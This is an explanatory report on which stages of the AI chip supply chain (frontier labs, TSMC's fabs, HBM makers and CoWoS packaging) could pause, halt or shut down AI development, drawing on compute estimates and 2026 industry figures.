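# AI chip supply chain chokepoints: what frontier labs and foundries such as TSMC could each stop

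## What can be stopped: model development, chip production or running chips

The AI chip supply chain consists of the companies that make, sell and operate the processors used for modern AI. Some stages have very few firms, and only a few companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable AI models on these chips. Governments already use this concentration. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Some researchers want to go further and use it to slow or halt AI development. Whether this would work depends on which company stops and what it stops doing.

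### Why AI needs so many chips

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to calculate. Factories make chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into individual chips. The central processor of an ordinary computer works through its tasks largely one after another, but AI models need enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains that general-purpose processors became impractical for this work. AI accelerators, or AI chips, replaced them. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first developed for video games. Some are custom designs such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

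Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, as it processes vast amounts of data. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and a hundred thousand would need about a month. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run near their peak speed. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the computing power, or "compute", used to train leading systems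 grew 350 million-fold over 13 years.

Running one copy of a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few can run it, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). But a popular service runs many copies at once. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs.

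Chips differ in power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses published specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of these were in operation.

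Many companies help produce an AI chip before a lab can use it. Nvidia, AMD and Google, for example, design AI chips but own no chip factories, or fabs. Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design, and TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, makes nearly all AI accelerators. Their fabs use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. A packager, often TSMC, joins the processor and memory on one silicon base. Cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, install the finished chips in data centers and rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use to train and run their models, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab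 belong to companies that own large numbers of chips.

### Three ways to stop

People who speak of "stopping AI" can mean any of three things, and each requires action from different companies.

| Kind of stop | Who has to act | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development pause | Frontier labs | Training of more capable models | Existing models, chip factories, data center construction |
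| Production halt | Foundries, or suppliers they cannot do without | Manufacture of new AI chips | All installed chips, for training as well as use |
| Shutdown | Owners and operators of data centers | Installed AI chips, altogether or beyond an enforced limit | Only what the limit allows |

The boundaries of a development pause are hard to draw, although it sounds like the simplest option because labs need only refrain from something. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, post-training (further training after the main run) and inference, and a pause may cover only one of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval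 and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and let people keep using current AI. The ban would start well below today's frontier. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without more compute.

A limit on training compute also misses the ability that models can gain after training, when their operators let them reason for longer or generate many answers and choose among them. This sometimes takes nearly as much compute as a small training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore argues that training thresholds can serve as a first filter but also need rules on inference.

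The other difficulty is participation. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all five paused, others would still have the rest, though much of it serves purposes such as ranking advertisements. Factories would also keep delivering chips. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that pace it would grow as much again during a one-year pause. Any new capacity left unused during the pause would then be immediately available for larger training runs, an effect known as hardware overhang.

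A production halt would stop the supply of new chips but not the use of existing ones. Labs could keep training models and serving users with the chips already in data centers, and for some weeks or months data centers would still be installing chips shipped before the halt. Barnett and his co-authors, who include a "chip production moratorium" among their plans, see verification as its main advantage. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab is idle, but learning what a running chip computes takes much closer inspection. The plan depends heavily on timing, since every month of production before the halt adds to the stock of chips that labs could keep using.

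Of the three options, only shutting down chips directly affects existing models. Barnett treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust any method of monitoring each other's chips. They would cut the power or physically disconnect the chips, and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. People would no longer be able to use existing AI. A milder version leaves the chips on but restricts them to approved models or workloads. In either case, the labs matter less than the companies that hold the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

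Authors use these words differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" for a capability that the world would have to build in advance, and "Halt" for a long-term moratorium on dangerous AI that governments would enforce through controls on specialized chips. This "Halt" covers much more than stopping chip production.

### Why researchers look to chips

An AI model depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as on chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make compute the easiest of these for a government to control.

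Outsiders can detect a large cluster of AI chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a large power connection. The largest data center in Epoch AI's data had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and by May 2026 the largest had about 760,000. But an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

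Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, a property that the paper calls excludability. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity.

Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can use chips' published specifications to work out what a cluster could train and how long it would take. There is no comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, for instance, are a poor guide to what a researcher can contribute.

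Finally, its supply is concentrated, with one maker of EUV machines, one dominant foundry and one dominant designer of data center GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input as high, medium or low on each property. They rate compute high on all four, while data, algorithms and talent are not high on any. These ratings are judgments, but they reflect a physical difference. Anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can easily copy it, even after the publisher takes down the original. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

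Trained models have the same weakness. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Frontier training also routinely leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that a developer has deleted them all. A lab can therefore stop training a new model, but it cannot recall one whose weights have escaped. Because weights need chips to run, stopping the hardware can stop models that their developers no longer control, but this works poorly if a few chips are enough. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

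The case for controlling compute is also most vulnerable here, because chips give leverage only as long as dangerous AI needs many of them, and better algorithms keep lowering the number. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would therefore take about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range and fewer than 30 at the high end, where controlling chip factories would give little leverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways to reduce the compute needed: distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

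Longer inference may preserve some of the leverage that comes from controlling chips. Barnett observes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on a great deal of hardware, only large, visible clusters could make it dangerous. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to say how long the leverage will last. For now, frontier models still depend on hundreds of thousands of chips, so it matters which stage of the chip supply anyone could stop.

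### Five tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers, so hard to replace, that stopping them stops everything that follows. A high market share does not settle the matter. Five questions do most of the work:

1. **How many suppliers are there?** A single company can stop a stage by its own decision. With several, each has a reason to take the orders that another turns down.
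2. **How long would it take to replace them?** Rivals may have spare capacity already, or they may need years to build factories and learn the process.
3. **How soon would others feel the stop?** A data center goes dark the moment its operator cuts the power. When a toolmaker stops shipping, the machines already in its customers' fabs go on working.
4. **How much of their output is for AI?** A supplier that also serves makers of phones and cars would stop those too, unless it can tell the orders apart.
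5. **Which government can compel them?** A company may have no wish to stop, and then the matter rests with the states whose law reaches it or the suppliers it depends on.

Wafer handlers, a type of chipmaking equipment, would make a poor chokepoint for AI chips, even though Japan has 88 percent of the world market. Lin reports that figure in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from around 2021. Wafer handlers do well on the fifth test, because a single government has authority over most of the supply. They do badly on the second, because the technology is relatively simple and producers in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China could probably expand. A Japanese embargo would also take effect slowly, since existing fabs already have their handlers and only new fabs and replacements would go short. Any shortage would affect chips of every kind, and AI chips are a small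 part of the total.

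## TSMC and the making of advanced logic chips

Finding another supplier is much harder for processors than for wafer handlers. TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators. Only Samsung and Intel also manufacture at the leading edge, and they have little spare capacity. If TSMC stopped production, far fewer new AI chips would be made for some years. The length of the shortage would depend on how long TSMC's customers needed to move their designs and how quickly Samsung and Intel could expand.

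### From a design to a working die

Nvidia, Google and other designers send a finished design to the foundry as a set of files, a step called tape-out. According to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026), the foundry then turns the design into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, and uses them to make engineering samples. Mass production starts only after the customer has tested and approved the samples.

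In the fab, machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the first mask's pattern onto it. A chemical bath washes away part of the film. Other machines etch into the uncovered areas or implant atoms that change how well the silicon conducts, then deposit a thin layer of metal or insulator on top. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, starting with the transistors and ending with the wires that connect them. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and typically spends three months or longer in the fab.

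Foundries label each generation of this technology, called a process or node, with a length such as "3 nanometers". The labels no longer match the size of the chip's features.

At the end, the foundry tests every die, which is a single chip before packaging. The yield is the share of dies that work. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced pattern can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have such a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. If 90 percent of dies work at one square centimeter, roughly the size of a phone processor, then only 43 percent would work at eight square centimeters (0.9⁸), about the size of Nvidia's H100. A wafer has room for about 60 H100 dies.

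The model underestimates yields for AI accelerators, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits. The H100's design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on. Still, a foundry can get good yields on phone chips and poor yields on AI accelerators made with the same process.

### Why so few companies can do it

Fabs are expensive to build. Samsung's new campus in Taylor, Texas, with two fabs, a packaging plant and a research center, will reportedly cost about $44 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, 2026). Nearly all of a foundry's costs are investments like this (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*), so an idle fab costs almost as much as a busy one. Only a company that expects to fill its fabs for years can afford to build them.

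Higher volume also improves the manufacturing process. Engineers find the causes of defects by studying finished wafers, so the foundry with the most orders has the most to learn from, and its better yields attract more orders. Samsung has experienced the reverse, and construction of its Taylor fab stalled in 2024 and 2025, reportedly because the fab had no committed customers and its planned process had yield problems. Record profits from its memory business let Samsung carry the losses, which a company with only a foundry could not have done.

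Customers have to share their product plans with a foundry years in advance, and a failure at the foundry can make them miss a whole product generation. TSMC sells no chips of its own, whereas Samsung and Intel do and may compete with their foundry customers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, argued on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that technology, manufacturing and customer trust determine which foundry wins orders, and that money and government support cannot replace them.

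A finished design also fits only one foundry's process. Every process has its own rules for the shape and spacing of circuit parts and its own library of ready-made circuits. Designers who move a chip to another foundry can keep its logic, but they have to redo the physical layout, check speed and power use again, pay for new masks and go through another round of samples. Tesla took on this work for AI5, its chip for self-driving systems, which both Samsung and TSMC will manufacture. Elon Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because the companies "translate designs to physical form differently".

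### How large TSMC's share is

Figures for TSMC's dominance run from about 70 to more than 90 percent, depending on what they count.

TSMC's share is highest in leading-edge chips. It makes more than 90 percent of them, according to Mint's article *‘No more wafers’* (December 2026). About 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Taiwan's share could fall as TSMC's American fabs grow, even if the company's share stays the same.

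The lower figures measure revenue across the whole foundry market, which includes cheap, older chips for cars and appliances. According to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 69.9 percent for 2025, up from 64.4 percent in 2024, and at 70.4 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that the share rose to a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent. AI depends on TSMC more than the foundry market as a whole does, because few other foundries can make a modern accelerator.

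AI is now the larger part of TSMC's advanced business, although the company does not report it separately. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators and ordinary server processors, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Chips for the two categories share production lines, so shutting TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs to stop AI accelerators would also stop iPhone processors. TSMC could avoid this by keeping the lines running and refusing only the AI orders.

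### Which fabs make AI chips

TSMC makes most AI accelerators on its 5-nanometer generation, which includes its 4-nanometer processes, and its 3-nanometer generation. Demand from AI servers kept both at full capacity in mid-2026. TSMC began mass production of its newest generation, 2 nanometers, at the end of 2025. Most of the dates for the main sites come from NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), an account of TSMC's October investor conference, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

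| Site | Process | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 5 and 3 nm | In production; two more 3 nm fabs due in early 2027 and early 2028 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | In production; yearly output to more than double in 2027 |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Equipment going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
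| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm | Under construction; first equipment due in September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | 2 nm or newer | Groundbreaking in March and December 2026 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older kinds of chips, such as image sensors, and its German project will serve car makers and industry. Neither could replace Taiwan's output of AI accelerators.

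TSMC plans ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona for $265 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Its original 2020 plan was for $12 billion. The first fab already supplies Apple and AMD in volume. The US government wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the fifth fab's groundbreaking on December 4 that the share had previously been less than 2 percent.

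For now, even chips made in Arizona depend on Taiwan. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so processors that need it must be shipped across the Pacific. Nearly all 2-nanometer production is in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs. The Stimson Center also points to the more than 300 Taiwanese companies that design, make, package and test chips close to one another. Their specialized equipment and workers are hard to bring together elsewhere.

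The United States has direct authority over TSMC's plants on American soil, so each new one gives it more control over production. But until the American packaging plants open, Taiwan could hold up Arizona chips that need packaging, as well as chips made in Taiwan.

### What Samsung and Intel could take over

Samsung has made 2-nanometer chips in volume since 2025, at first mainly for its own phones. Estimates of its yield vary widely. Analysts put it at about 50 percent in September 2025 and treat 60 percent as the minimum for a commercial process, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026). Tom's Hardware put it at about 55 percent for April 2026. By September, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) cited reports of about 80 percent.

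None of these numbers comes from Samsung, and they may refer to different versions of the process. They are also a poor guide to yields on large AI chips. If 80 percent is the yield for a die of one square centimeter, the simple model above gives 17 percent for one the size of an H100. Spare circuits would raise that, and a designer could split the processor into smaller dies, but both have to be part of the chip's design.

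Samsung makes some AI chips but lacks spare capacity. *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026) reports that Samsung manufactures inference chips for Groq and has discussed a custom 2-nanometer chip with Anthropic. Samsung also has a contract to make accelerators for the Japanese company Preferred Networks. Orders fill its 4-nanometer lines through 2027, and it has set quotas that favor existing customers. Its Taylor fab should add up to 50,000 wafers a month at full production, but Tesla, Broadcom and Arm may already have claimed years of that output. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) still described Broadcom's orders as potential, and tied Samsung's comeback to good yields at Taylor.

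Intel's most advanced process, 18A, is at an earlier commercial stage. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer and said yields had reached about 70 percent, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). He did not name the customer or give the size of the order. The contract covers 18A-P, an improved version of the process that entered low-volume trial production in June. In March, Intel's chief financial officer had said that results still varied strongly from wafer to wafer, and the company did not expect normal industry yields until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Tan acknowledged in October that Intel could not meet demand for its own processors, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*.

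A fourth leading-edge manufacturer is unlikely to emerge soon. Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan a joint chip factory called Terafab, but in October Wei confirmed that they were discussing it with TSMC and insisted that TSMC would have to run any resulting plant. A plant run by TSMC would add capacity but not an independent supplier.

### How long a replacement would take

Wei says moving a product to a new foundry takes about five years, including the time to learn the technology, make test chips and prepare capacity. He has an obvious interest in making a switch look hard. Tesla's case suggests a switch can be faster. Tesla signed its contract with Samsung in July 2025 and expects volume production in 2027, about two years later. But Samsung already had the building and a working process, and Tesla was willing to produce two versions of AI5 to have a second supplier.

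New fabs take longer, with Wei estimating two to three years for construction. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, using a process it had already perfected in Taiwan. Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021 and promised production by late 2024, then delayed it to 2025, 2026 and finally 2027, partly because it switched from the planned 4-nanometer process to a 2-nanometer one. TSMC itself takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

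If TSMC alone stopped, the first replacement chips would come from production lines that Samsung and Intel diverted from other customers. Together they make less than a tenth of the world's leading-edge chips, so most of the shortfall would remain even if they made only AI chips. Accelerators redesigned for Samsung's Taylor fab and Intel's existing fabs could begin to arrive in quantity after two or three years. Matching TSMC's current output would probably take more than five years, because both companies would have to build many fabs and raise their yields on large dies. They might do it faster if they could hire TSMC's engineers and buy the machines TSMC had ordered.

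The shortage is already making TSMC easier to replace. Its order books are full, which is pushing demand toward other foundries and packaging companies (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). Each design that Samsung or Intel brings into production would shorten the customer's delay if TSMC later stopped.

### The shortage of 2026

Early in 2026, TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom to make more AI chips, according to a report in The Information summarized in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. Broadcom wanted the capacity for Google's TPUs. Wei had told investors that TSMC could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced chips. In July, an analyst asked him whether demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above supply, or much more. He would not give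 a number but called the gap "very big".

Such figures probably exaggerate what customers would actually buy, because companies that expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need. Wei said in July that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that the combined total was no longer true. TSMC therefore also talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers, and checks the progress of their data centers so that its chips do not end up in storage.

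TSMC's earlier caution helps explain the shortage. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, although ChatGPT had set off the AI boom in November 2022. Spending rose 37 percent to $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion, and Wei said he was "very nervous" about the plan, which would be a disaster if demand did not last. A decision by the labs to slow down could end that demand. When calls for such a slowdown grew in October, the market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that chipmakers would feel the effects quickly (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

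TSMC has since become much bolder about expanding. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and by October it was building and equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Little of this will increase supply in the short run. Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and would mainly raise supply in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work and getting more wafers out of existing fabs.

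By December, money may no longer have been the main limit on TSMC's expansion. At the Arizona groundbreaking, Wei told his customers he had no more wafers to share and blamed ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research for delivering too few machines, according to UDN's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了 幽默點名 ASML 、應材等給足設備*. He was joking with suppliers in the audience, and he had reason to deflect customers' complaints. In July, TSMC's chief financial officer had said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. TSMC's spending is consistent with slow deliveries but does not prove them. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so reaching even the low end of its budget required more than $19 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third.

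### Does TSMC already limit the pace of AI?

Stratechery argues that TSMC has been slowing AI, though no one decided that it should. Because a fab takes years to build, the chips available in 2026 depend on what TSMC invested around 2023, when it did not share its customers' optimism. TSMC bears the cost of empty fabs if it builds too much, while the cloud companies lose potential revenue if it builds too little. TSMC therefore has good reason to build less than its customers forecast they will need. Stratechery concludes that only a serious competitor would change this, because TSMC would then lose business by holding back.

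Wei's statements partly support the argument. In January he reported that cloud companies had arranged their power supply years earlier and had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. But he was relaying the claims of customers who wanted more chips from TSMC and so had good reason to stress the shortage.

Analysts on the July call raised other possible limits. One mentioned delays in data center construction and the supply of power, and another asked about the rising cost of memory. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. He also mentioned shortages of testing machines and of the simple chips that manage power in data centers.

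An AI cluster needs processors, memory, packaging and electricity in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of these limits how fast clusters can be built. Once it becomes plentiful, another becomes the limit. If packaging is the scarcest, TSMC's investment decisions still matter, because it does most of that work too. If memory or power is the scarcest, more TSMC fabs would lead to few additional clusters. Evidence from 2026 suggests that several of these inputs are about equally scarce, and TSMC is responsible for at least two of them, so it is hard to say how much faster AI would have grown if TSMC had invested earlier.

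In a deliberate slowdown, which input is scarcest matters only if the cut is small. If memory were the scarcest, TSMC could make somewhat fewer processors without reducing the number of finished accelerators. A complete stop in its fabs would end most accelerator production whichever input had been scarcest, once customers had used up the processors in stock or in packaging.

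## Memory and packaging, the stages most specific to AI chips

AI accelerators share production lines in TSMC's logic fabs with phone and computer processors, but high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging have had few uses outside AI chips. In 2025, four AI chip designers used about nine-tenths of the world's supply of both, so halting either stage would have affected little besides AI chips. But high-bandwidth memory has three suppliers, and rival packagers can expand faster than rival foundries.

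### Making high-bandwidth memory

When a model produces text, the processor repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory and often has to wait for them. Ordinary memory sits on separate modules with a narrow connection to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and has a far wider connection, typically 1,024 data lines per stack, according to SemiWiki's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Wiki* (2020).

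Naji's *Total Recall* puts the speed of one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes a second for a module of ordinary DDR5 memory. Nvidia's B300 can read all 288 gigabytes in its eight stacks in about 0.03 seconds. Reading the same amount from eight of the fastest DDR5 modules would take about 0.36 seconds.

Each stack consists of DRAM dies, the kind of memory chip found in phones and computers. The memory maker etches holes through the dies and fills them with metal to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then stacks eight or twelve dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. One bad die or joint can ruin the stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99 percent chance of being sound, 89 percent of the stacks work (0.99¹²). At 95 percent per layer, only 54 percent do.

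Such losses, and the space the vertical wires take up, help explain why HBM needs so much factory capacity. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the newest generation.

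### Why only three companies supply it

A company has to make good DRAM before it can make HBM, and few companies do. Samsung had 38 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 29 percent and Micron 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT followed with 9 percent.

HBM also has to work with a particular processor in a particular package, so the memory maker, the chip designer and the foundry must develop it together, as TechInsights' *The HBM race* explains. SK Hynix partnered with AMD in 2013, and their first product went on sale two years later. Despite this experience, SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals of its HBM4 in 2026, which delayed customers' approval, according to a TrendForce analysis cited in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

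SK Hynix still had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent (EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the figures total 101 because of rounding). Samsung's share had been 21 percent a quarter earlier. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter.

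Orders can therefore move among SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron within months, but only as far as their capacity allows. All three were effectively sold out in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. If SK Hynix alone stopped, about half the supply would be lost, and the other two could not soon replace it. South Korea has authority over SK Hynix and Samsung, which together hold roughly four-fifths of the market. To stop the rest, it would need the United States to act on Micron.

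Memory makers might lose little money by stopping HBM production. They can use much of the same equipment for ordinary DRAM, and SK Hynix moved some capacity that way when its HBM4 was late. Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on HBM, or passed them. At their ratio of three to one, each wafer moved from HBM to ordinary DRAM would also yield about three times as much memory for phones, computers and servers, where memory is scarce too.

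The suppliers also depend on specialized equipment. Hanmi was once SK Hynix's only supplier of the machines that bond the layers of a stack. When SK Hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanwha, at a higher price, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025).

### Joining processor and memory

In an ordinary package, the chip sits on a substrate, a small circuit board made of organic material. The substrate's wires are too coarse for HBM. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has five active stacks, so more than 5,000 data lines must run between the memory and the processor over a very short distance.

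TSMC's solution is a thin piece of silicon, the interposer, between the chips and the substrate. A fab prints the interposer's wires with the same methods it uses for chips, so they can be much finer than the substrate's. The name CoWoS, "chip on wafer on substrate", describes the order of the work. TSMC bonds the processor and the memory stacks side by side onto the interposer, mounts the assembly on an organic substrate and tests it. The H100's processor sits in the center with six positions for memory around it. In the 80-gigabyte version, a blank piece of silicon fills one of these positions for structural support, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI capacity constraints*.

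A failure at this point wastes the processor and all the attached memory. TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for packages with up to 12 stacks (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*). Testing also takes up more and more capacity. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and the new Rubin chips could take seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

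The original version, CoWoS-S, uses one solid silicon interposer and can hold two processor dies and eight memory stacks. Larger interposers are hard to make, so TSMC developed CoWoS-L, which places small silicon bridges only where the chips need the densest wiring. Nvidia and AMD have adopted CoWoS-L. TrendForce expects it to remain the main way of packaging AI chips until 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*.

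### How much of each stage AI chips use

Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish how much of their output goes into AI chips. Epoch AI therefore estimated how much was used from early 2024 to the end of 2025 by the four largest designers of AI accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Epoch AI first estimated the world's supply of each component. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometer wafers by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Assuming TSMC has 90 percent of such capacity, the world total was about 445,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI took analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. It measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025.

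Next it estimated how many chips each designer had produced. Companies report revenue by division, not by chip, so it divided that revenue by estimated prices and made assumptions about the mix of products. It then added chips that had used components but not yet earned revenue. These included Nvidia's and AMD's inventories and about 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that could not be sold in China because of new export rules.

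Finally, it converted chips into components. The formula for logic is:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A million H100s would take about 24,500 wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact prices and yields, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reported the median.

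Epoch AI first published a figure of more than 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM in 2025 and about 12 percent for advanced logic. Its revised method gives slightly lower shares:

| Component | Four designers in 2025, first estimate | Four designers in 2025, revised estimate | Nvidia alone, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% | 69% |
| CoWoS capacity | Over 90% | About 87% | 59% |
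| 3- and 5-nanometer logic wafers | About 12% | About 10% | 7% |

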